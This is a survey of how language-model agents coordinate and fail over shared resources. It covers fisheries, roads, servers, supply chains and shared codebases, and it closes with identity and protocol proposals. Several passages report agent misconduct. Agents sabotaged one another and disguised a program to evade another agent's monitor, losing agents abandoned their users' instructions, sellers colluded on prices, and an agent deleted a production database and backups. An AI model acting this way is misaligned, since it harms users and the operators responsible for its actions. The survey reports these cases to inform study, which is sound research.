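AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide while it fixed the race condition. By 28 October, the corrected version was running in every region. AWS's summary does not describe the correction in detail, but *AWS DynamoDB US-East-1 Outage Explained* (Bellew, 2025) outlines two safeguards, either of which would have prevented the empty record: checking the plan's version at the moment of writing, and refusing to delete a plan that is in use.

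Howard also described a longer-term project to divide DynamoDB into separate cells, each with its own DNS management, so that one mistake can't affect the whole region. The team is considering a slow path for routine updates. Most new plans came from non-urgent changes, and with fewer plans, the delayed Enactor would not have fallen so many versions behind.

None of the announced changes adds back-off. Back-off protects a service only if enough clients use it, whereas a service can enforce a rate limit itself, even on clients that belong to other companies. The Enactors already used back-off, and the delay contributed to the outage by letting one Enactor's version check go out of date. A program that waits before acting therefore needs to recheck that the action is still correct immediately before it acts.

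## Language-model agents competing for a limited resource

In the main experiments on AI agents sharing a limited resource, a language model runs each agent. The model reads a description of the situation and replies with a choice, such as how many fish to catch or which server to use. Each agent pursues a goal stated in words instead of minimizing a known formula, so the theorems about predictive controllers don't apply directly.

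A bad result can occur because the agents, like the predictive controllers, settle at a poor equilibrium or never settle at all. It can also occur because similar models react to the same information in the same way and crowd into one option. Many of these games are small enough for researchers to calculate the equilibria, which helps to tell these causes apart.

### Fishing from one lake

An early test was GovSim, a set of three games that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In the first, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to that limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. The other two games use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river.

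If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100. Over the 12 months of the game, each agent can catch 120 tons this way. If each tries to catch 12 tons every month, the stock falls to 80, then to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

GPT-4o, the most successful model, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, but most of the 15 models never did. Several used up the resource in the first month, which gave each agent an average of 20 tons instead of 120.

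This game has a poor equilibrium, because an agent that holds back saves nothing if the other four try to empty the lake. But many language models also misjudged the consequences of their own catches. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose an amount without any group interaction, these models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. The controllers in the chemical plants, by contrast, failed even though their models of the plants were accurate.

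Removing the monthly discussion increased overuse by about 22% among the four strongest models. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took too much extended the average survival time by four months. However, the reminder also stated the largest sustainable catch, so part of the benefit may have come from doing the calculation for them. The agreements were fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

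### Newer models that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harder version of the fishery. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings couldn't cover that need. In half of the main runs, the agents could also write laws as short programs and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or remove a member.

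| Lake | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Runs completed with nobody starving, no laws | Runs completed with nobody starving, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage covers 40 runs. In the abundant lake without laws, the group lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, averaged over all eight models, though sometimes with fewer than five members left. The best model of 2024 reached 53% in the original games. The rules differ too much for an exact comparison, but newer models seem to manage an abundant resource better.

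Laws may have helped further, but the improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Catch limits made up nearly half of all proposals, and about 35% of them passed. Since laws could also do other things, the experiment does not isolate the effect of quotas or penalties.

In the smallest lake, the sustainable catch eventually feeds exactly four agents. Agents often proposed removing a member, but they passed only 1.6% of the laws whose preview named the member to be removed. Rehm then put different versions of one removal law to repeated votes. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the member to be removed, and 55% were in favour when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effect yet.

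When the agents started with a shared reserve of 100 units, the success rate in this lake rose from 2.5% to 27.5% of runs, mostly because they redistributed the reserve. Letting the models reason for longer raised the success rate by the same amount, but all of those successes involved removing members.

### Fifty drivers and two roads

In a congestion game, an option becomes less attractive as more agents choose it. Rosenthal showed in 1973 that such games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, as *The Coordination Gap* (2026) explains. When people in experiments decide whether to enter a market of limited size, the number who enter tends to end up near the efficient level.

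Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. A trip on a road with n agents takes 20 + 80·n/50 minutes. With an even split, everyone needs 60 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would need 61.6. The even split is therefore an equilibrium and the best outcome for the group.

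The agents knew their own travel times on the previous five days. Some groups also received a daily message.

| Daily message | Average trip | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all agents switch roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | Swings that become smaller |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The same, with a warning that many others may switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96% stay on one road |

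Without a message, the agents did not converge. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road switched, and 48 of the 50 ended up on the other road. The electric vehicles that all moved to whichever hour had been cheaper the night before would oscillate in the same way.

The warning led the agents to settle into a pattern that was not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road, each needs 95.2 minutes, while one that switched alone would need only 26.4. They apparently avoided the empty road because they expected the others to rush there. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, although such explanations don't necessarily reflect how the model chose. None of the ten groups left this pattern when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds.

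Groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split between the roads, and their trips averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw the travel times or the warning. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, so their choices partly balanced out. The agents differed much less from one another. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents, also in groups of 20, took the recommended road less than 10% of the time.

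Warning only a few of the agents also created useful differences among them. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when every agent saw yesterday's travel times. When 5 agents received the warning instead, the average fell to 65 minutes, but it rose to 80 with 15 warned and 95 with all 20.

When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. In such a group, someone who let an agent choose their road would have been worse off than someone who chose for themselves.

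### Nine jobs and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, reduced the problem to a single decision. Nine agents each have one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A can take six jobs and server B can take two. Server A has recovered from a failure, but the status report still lists it as down. Every agent also sees a record of a job that server A has just completed. All nine agents receive the same text and can't communicate.

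The servers can complete eight jobs if, for example, seven agents choose A and two choose B. This split is also the only equilibrium in which no agent randomizes its choice. Each agent at A has a 6/7 chance of success, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved to B. If all nine choose A, each has only a 2/3 chance, and an agent that moved to B would be certain to succeed.

GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests to server A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. The agents in each test made similar choices because they ran on the same model and read the same text. A poor equilibrium can't explain these losses, and neither can a failure to converge, because there was only one decision.

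The agents did not copy one another, and each answer was a separate draw from the model. But if the model almost always answers A, all nine agents will almost always request A. Even if every agent chose A with the best shared probability, about 74%, the servers would complete only 7.4 jobs on average, because the number of agents choosing each server would vary by chance.

To make the agents differ, Ezaki and colleagues gave them random numbers without explaining what the numbers were for. The table shows the average number of completed jobs.

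| Model | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Across all groups, Sol chose A 160 of 216 times when agents in a group had the same number and 158 times when they had different numbers. The improvement therefore came from agents in the same group choosing differently, not from a change in how often they chose A. Haiku ignored the numbers until it was given a rule to choose B for low numbers and A for all others. It then followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs.

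Telling Luna and Haiku how many competitors they had did not reduce crowding overall. Information about the recovered server still helped some models. Without the record of the successful job, Sol completed only 2.1 jobs. Crowding does no harm when there is enough capacity. With six jobs left instead of nine, server A could take them all.

Agents can also differ by having separate roles, but a role label alone may not be enough to coordinate them. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model try to collect eight balls in at most ten steps. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. When randomness in the model's answers was switched off, the pair never collected all eight in time, even when one agent was labelled the "Leader" and the other the "Follower".

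Asking each agent to predict the other helped, but when they had to divide the balls, only about 30% of the predictions were right. Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and take the part that matched its role. This raised the success rate across their tests to nearly 100%, from 71% when agents predicted each other. In GovSim without communication, it raised the total gain from 207 to 400.

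### Do more capable models do worse?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that greater capability can make collective problems worse. Their paper opens with a scenario set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems react to the apparent demand. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants while hundreds of people can't get a meal.

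This imaginary scene illustrates the argument and is not an experiment or a simulation. The formal statements in the main text are definitions rather than theorems. One defines the gap between a system's performance on past data and its performance once other agents respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system that exploits past patterns more aggressively gives others more reason to adapt, which makes those patterns disappear faster. They expect this effect to be stronger for more capable systems.

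They also argue that predicting other agents is not enough, because a forecast can change the behaviour it describes. The road experiment supports this point, but most of its agents ignored an almost empty road for dozens of rounds, so they did not fail by adapting too quickly.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that stronger models do worse. It uses the El Farol problem, named after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. In the main comparison, four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for two. An agent scored a point for going when there was room or for staying away when too many others went, and otherwise lost a point. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller ones. Agents that flipped coins would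 exceed it in about 31%.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap between large and small models. Self-interested agents should also not be expected to match the coin-flip benchmark. Under this scoring rule, going and staying are equally good when each agent goes with about 65% probability, and four such agents would exceed the capacity in about 57% of rounds. This poor equilibrium could therefore explain the smaller models' result, but not the whole excess among the larger ones.

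In Mori and Johnson's games with three agents and one place, the agents' choices were barely correlated from round to round, although Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning synchronizes the agents. Agents with an "optimistic" personality exceeded the capacity 89% of the time, mainly because each of them went in most rounds. Three agents that each went independently in 80% of rounds would exceed it about 90% of the time.

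In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the agents could talk to one another. According to Mori and Johnson, attendance among the 20 agents settled slightly above the bar's capacity.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm the group depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents built on very small models competed for between one and six places over 500 rounds. Using different models and letting the agents learn from experience increased overload when there was room for fewer than about half of them, and reduced it when there was more room. But the simplest population, which did best under scarcity, consisted of calculated coin flips with exactly the right probability, so the comparison shows the value of well-chosen randomness more than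 that of simpler AI models.

The road experiment gave mixed results too. With the warning, letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered shortened the average trip from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning, and their trips averaged 92 minutes.

Capability seems to help most when agents have to foresee the consequences of their actions, as in the fishery. It helps less reliably when similar agents have to do different things to succeed.

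### Orders that grow along a supply chain

Companies in a supply chain have to plan ahead because orders take time to arrive. In the Beer Game, a classic teaching exercise, a retailer orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory. Each pays for unsold stock and for late deliveries, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Small changes in demand can grow as they pass up a supply chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. Suppose customers buy 5 cases a week instead of 4, and each player orders twice the increase it sees in order to rebuild its stock. The retailer then orders 2 extra cases, the wholesaler 4, the distributor 8 and the factory 16. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found this effect in teams of identical language-model agents, although their orders varied less than people's do. Sharing information reduced the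 effect for most groups.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had four agents play the game for 25 weeks, 30 times with each model. Newer models did much better. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, to 33% below those of student teams. Qwen-3 4B, a small model trained to reason, beat the students by 77%.

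| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Change with a spending limit | Change when all agents see current customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | −3% | −7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | −25% | −18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | −41% | −25% |

Results varied widely between runs. Even with the same customer demand and instructions, the worst run with GPT-5 mini cost more than twice the average. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied little from run to run, but those of the distributor and the factory varied much more, and this variation grew as the weeks passed.

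Long and colleagues blame this on poor ordering habits, such as overreacting to late deliveries and forgetting about goods already on the way. Delays then carry each mistake up the chain and into later weeks. Competing goals can't explain the problem, because all four players share the goal of keeping the whole chain's costs low. Crowding into the same choice can't explain it either, because each player has a different position and sees different orders.

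Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers and using the most common one did not make the results more consistent, because the model repeated the same faulty reasoning. Further training that rewarded good results for the whole supply chain improved reliability most. A spending limit is simpler because it requires no training, and it prevents the largest panic orders. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its swings cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with this added information than with the current week's demand alone.

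## AI agents working in the same software environment

In the games with fish, roads and servers, agents could only choose from the options the researchers gave them. Agents that write software can also change one another's work, for example by editing the same file or stopping another agent's program. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents built on its Claude models shared code, servers, a job queue or a market. Some failures came from conflicting goals, as under noncooperative control, but others occurred among agents with the same goal.

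### Three agents told to rewrite one program

In one experiment, Anthropic started three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same Python program on a fourth machine, one in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would not stop it.

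Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but that figure includes runs in which an agent locked the others out before agreeing to one.

The escalation resembles noncooperative control. If another agent keeps stopping your program, your best response is to stop theirs first or hide yours better, which gives them a reason to do the same. In the small plant with strong coupling, the controllers' plans likewise moved further from equilibrium each round until they reached the input limits.

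The controllers understood each other's plans exactly, whereas these agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, which is a model error. The agents' goals were also incompatible from the start, because only one version could replace the original program. The underlying cause was contradictory instructions, which the agents could not follow without disappointing someone.

In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which version performed best. This gave them a common objective, but they still had to agree on what to measure, much as separate owners of a plant would have to agree on how to weight their goals. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their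 users' instructions.

### Many agents editing one codebase

Agents with a common goal can still interfere with one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which become part of the shared code only when someone merges them.

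In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on one another's files and still merged most of their changes.

Outdated copies probably caused many of these conflicts. If two agents start from the same version and one merges its change first, the other's change may no longer fit. If agents keep to separate files, they are less tightly coupled, although the files may still depend on one another. Successful merging also didn't make the games good, since all of them were hard to understand and didn't run at a speed suited to people.

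Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why agents fail to combine their work. In *CooperBench*, they gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same code, and the two could exchange messages at any time. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent assigned both features.

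Exchanging messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly increase success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and found three main causes:

- In 42%, an agent knew about its partner's work but acted as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent didn't keep a promise or made one that its partner could not check.
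- In 26%, communication broke down, for instance because a question went unanswered.

These are mostly model errors. An agent that ignores its partner's plan behaves like a decentralized controller, even though it has the information that a noncooperative controller would use. Agents that break their promises would also undermine the schemes in which controllers stay close to their announced plans.

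On a set of 46 tasks, success fell as groups grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brings another feature that has to work, that would explain only part of this drop. If each feature failed independently at the rate implied by the pairs, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

### Correct actions based on outdated information

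Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many apparent communication failures are timing problems. In a stale read, an agent acts on information that has since changed. In a lost update, two agents edit copies of the same file, and the second to save erases the first's work. Language-model agents are especially prone to these problems because they may reason for minutes between reading something and acting on it.

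In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded an example on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that runs many software services. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a copy of one service that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

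| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three with the wrong version |
| 4.5 s | B reads the version of one of these services |
| 6.1 s | B creates a canary with the same wrong version |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the wrong version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the right version. The agents' goals did not conflict, so a common goal would not have solved the problem.

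Lyu and colleagues write that a stronger model would not have acted differently. That seems overstated, because A's final check listed the canary and A dismissed it as outside its task. A more careful agent might have inspected the canary. B, however, had no sign that the version it had copied was about to change.

Databases usually prevent such errors with locks that a program holds until it has finished. Another method lets programs run without locks but restarts any program whose information has changed. Both methods waste a lot of time when agents read widely and think slowly. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried notifying each agent of relevant changes so that it could repair only the affected part of its work. They tested ten pairs of tasks, including the canary case, and ran each method ten times on each pair.

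| Method | Average speed compared with taking turns | Time for the canary case | Canary correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Restart after a conflict | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Notify and repair | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Yes |

With locks, each agent often ended up waiting for something the other had locked, and the system had to restart one of them. In 5 of 100 trials with notification, an agent misjudged whether a change mattered. Agents without any coordination succeeded in only 13% of trials, but the researchers designed each pair of tasks to conflict, so this is not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary work.

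Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had similar trouble with locks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents sharing a locked coordination file got only as much done as two or three would, because they spent most of their time waiting. Some forgot to release their locks and others changed the file without taking the lock, so a lock added to prevent one failure can give models new ways to make errors.

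### Many agents responding to the same problem

Anthropic also asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested access up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests but accepted only 117 jobs.

Anthropic attributes this to similar agents making similar choices. Conflicting goals probably contributed too. If sending requests more often improves an agent's chances, each agent has a reason to do it, even though the requests together overwhelm the system. Agents built on different models would have the same incentive.

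In a project to write a C compiler, agents interfered with one another by responding similarly, even though they all had the same goal. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 work on one codebase for two weeks. The agents reserved tasks by creating files in the shared repository, which worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, and reserving tasks did not divide the work within it. As a result, all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

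Carlini solved the problem by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with an established one, so different agents found different bugs. Random numbers had a similar effect in the server experiment.

Cursor created the same kind of crowding by requiring perfect code before every change. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that one small error could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with one another. The company then allowed small errors to remain for a while, and their number stayed low and steady. Under the strict rule, every agent had responded to the same error as if no other agent were working on it, like the companies that together overcorrected a power shortage.

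Similar agents can also coordinate in ways that harm others. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximize its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched prices to the penny without one by watching a public list. This spared the sellers a price war, but the buyers, whose costs were not part of any agent's goal, would have been better off if the sellers had competed.

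### Six agents in a live environment

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents in a less controlled setting in February 2026. The agents had lasting memory and email accounts, and they could run programs and communicate through the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks.

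In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The researcher deliberately gave them no stopping point, so they continued for about an hour before stopping on their own. During that time, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux started a background program that would check for new messages indefinitely.

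With two agents, each message produces one reply, so the traffic stays constant. If three agents each answered every message from the other two, the number of messages would double each round and reach 1,024 in the tenth.

In an earlier test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. This model error lasted about six minutes. Ash identified the mistake but did not intervene.

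Two other agents, Doug and Mira, worked together well. Doug had learned to download research papers and tried to teach Mira, assuming their machines were set up the same way. When the instructions failed, Mira investigated the cause instead of only reporting the failure, and the two adapted the method to Mira's machine.

These cases show that agents can create lasting work for one another through ordinary messages. They provide little evidence about conflicting edits, because each agent had its own machine.

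### Which failures resemble noncooperative control

| Failure | Main cause | Resembles noncooperative control? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage between agents rewriting one program | Contradictory instructions that created conflicting goals | Yes, but no outcome could satisfy all three instructions |
| Flooded job queue | Conflicting goals and no limit on requests | Probably, since each agent could gain by asking more often |
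| Abandoned changes to the game | Probably outdated copies of the code | No, the agents shared a goal |
| Incompatible features in CooperBench | Model errors | No, agents often ignored the plans they received |
| Canary with the wrong version | Stale information and no lock | No, the goals were compatible |
| Repeated fixes to the kernel | No lock on the bug itself | No, the agents shared a goal |
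| Rush to fix small errors at Cursor | A rule that was too strict | No, this is closer to decentralized control |
| Hour-long conversation | An instruction with no stopping point | No, both agents did what the researcher had asked |

A common objective could therefore help directly with only the first two failures. Even with that objective, someone would have to choose the programming language, and the agents would still have to divide the queue's capacity.

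### What helped agents work together

Coordination was easiest when agents did not depend on one another's results. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. Agents working separately found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, but their instructions limited them to certain parts of the code. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group found more mainly because it was free to search elsewhere, although its agents also built tools and specialized.

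For work with more dependencies, Cursor eventually used planners that divided the project into tasks. Workers completed these tasks on their own copies of the code without talking to one another. Hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for a week, making up to about 1,000 changes per hour. Lin describes the result as almost entirely runnable, but with some errors.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) tested a similar design. A manager divided the work according to which parts depended on others, and each agent worked on a separate copy. Tests determined which changes the system kept. Yang and colleagues reported that this design scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent. Several agents without separate copies scored 55.5%, lower than the single agent.

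Early and specific communication helps too. In *CooperBench*, merge conflicts occurred in 29% of runs when an agent's first message contained a plan, and in 52% otherwise. Successful pairs also named more files and line numbers, specifying exactly where each agent would work. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) let agents claim files and announce their progress in a shared workspace. They concluded that this coordination mattered more than parallel work or automatic merging.

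Assigning roles in a prompt may not be enough to coordinate agents. In the fantasy-game experiment, naming one agent chief executive or specifying which teams to form made little difference. Cursor's system, by contrast, controlled who received each task and who saw the result. The comparison is only suggestive because Cursor also changed its models and instructions along the way.

### How much the experiments show about real deployments

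These experiments can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic used identical models and gave the rewriting agents instructions that were bound to conflict. It expects deployed agents to behave less alike because they will have different backgrounds and often different models. However, they may run for months, and those belonging to different companies may have no shared forum or manager.

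Results that depend on a model's behaviour may also go out of date quickly. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 differed greatly in the game experiment, and the *CooperBench* results come from even older models. Stale reads will probably remain a problem for longer, because even an excellent model can't account for a change that nobody has reported to it.

There is still little public evidence from production systems. Anthropic based its rewriting experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. In *When your agents start breaking each other's code*, Welty gives a first-hand account of two agents on a project called Authexis that independently modified the same file. One of them also created database locks that crashed the production system. This is one developer's account, so it confirms that such failures happen but not how often.

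In one better-known incident, from April 2026, a single coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mostly reviews incidents in which agents worked together to get around restrictions, rather than interfering with one another.

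Some companies also limit what their agents can change. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's coding service Kiro. About 97% of its actions only read information. Reading can't make another agent's information outdated, but enough requests can still overload a system, as in the job-queue experiment.

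That restriction may loosen if agents take over more of the work of keeping services running. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares such agents to automated control systems because both act to keep a system healthy. If several agents respond to the same alarm, each will need information about what the others have already done before it acts.

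## Proposals for coordinating deployed AI agents

The guarantees from control engineering rest on assumptions that deployed AI agents rarely meet.

| Assumption | Guarantee that fails without it | Deployed AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | A cooperatively controlled plant approaches its target because the forecast cost falls at every step | Nobody has an exact model of a market or a cloud region |
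| Fixed, explicit objectives | No round of exchange raises the shared cost | Goals are written instructions, which an agent may interpret differently each time |
| Truthful plans | The cooperative proofs, and the bounds on how far controllers may depart from announced plans | Agents sometimes break promises to one another |
| Known set of agents | Plans or prices converge because the step size suits the number of agents | Anyone can start more agents at any time |
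| Common clock | Averaging the controllers' proposals is safe because all of them revise the same plans | Agents read at different times and may reason for minutes before acting |
| One owner who can change objectives | The centralized optimum is the only equilibrium | Each company decides what its own agents pursue |

A system that loses a guarantee may still work, since feedback corrects many errors, but someone has to test it instead of relying on a proof.

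Where the agents run determines how many of these assumptions an owner can restore. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. One organization may govern all the agents, several organizations may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. A single owner can give all its agents the same objective and timetable, but nobody can do this for all the agents on public infrastructure.

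AI agents have an advantage over predictive controllers because they can negotiate. A controller sends its neighbours a list of numbers, which the neighbours can use only if they have the right model. An AI agent can explain, for example, why it needs a server until five o'clock and ask whether another agent could wait.

An agreement doesn't remove the incentive to break it, however. In the earlier example, where two agents each prefer to run at 1, either one saves 1 by breaking an agreement to stay at 0. A penalty of more than 1 would make the agreement an equilibrium, but someone would have to notice the breach, find out whose agent was responsible and collect the penalty.

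### Identifying agents and their owners

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency, warns that people commonly share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish who did what. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. Permissions should be narrow and short-lived, because anyone who obtains a long-lived access key can use it. Companies can do much of this with existing standards. It is harder with consumer agents, because a shop doesn't control its customers' agents and may mistake them for people.

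NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It has three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent identity and security (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The first requests for comments closed in March and April. In one of them, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the NCCoE asked how companies might identify agents and what information is essential. A post in August drew on the answers. NIST was still planning its more detailed publications at that point. In October, Booth (2026) followed the post with design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

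The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that agents and users expect more detailed results than identity systems can yet deliver. The US government itself has no unified way to identify agents across its agencies, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

*Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) proposes that several competing registrars issue identities to agents, so that no single organization can decide which agents may take part. However, competition might reward the registrars that check applicants least. Agents with security hardware would receive the highest level of trust, but others could still join at a lower level. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and which is not a standard. Drake revised it in May, and that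 version was due to expire on 24 November.

An operator who knows how many agents are active can choose a safer step size. But if the agents' identifiers don't show which model each one uses, the operator can't tell how many are likely to react in similar ways.

Identifying agents also affects the people behind them. Flanagan (2026) raises this issue in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after an IETF meeting where agent identification was a recurring theme. An identifier that an agent uses everywhere could reveal its owner's purchases, searches and working hours. Cryptographic methods could let an agent prove that it has an accountable owner without naming that person. But to enforce a limit per owner, a service still has to recognize when two agents have the same owner.

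### Protocols, reservations and locks

Agents from different companies also need a common format for their requests. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google released the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 to pass tasks between agents. Many standards bodies are now working on related problems. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds that two of the main ones duplicate each other's work less directly than one might expect.

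A protocol can define the format of messages, but it can't ensure that agents report their plans truthfully or that their combined requests fit the available capacity. The programming agents in *CooperBench* often failed even though they could exchange messages.

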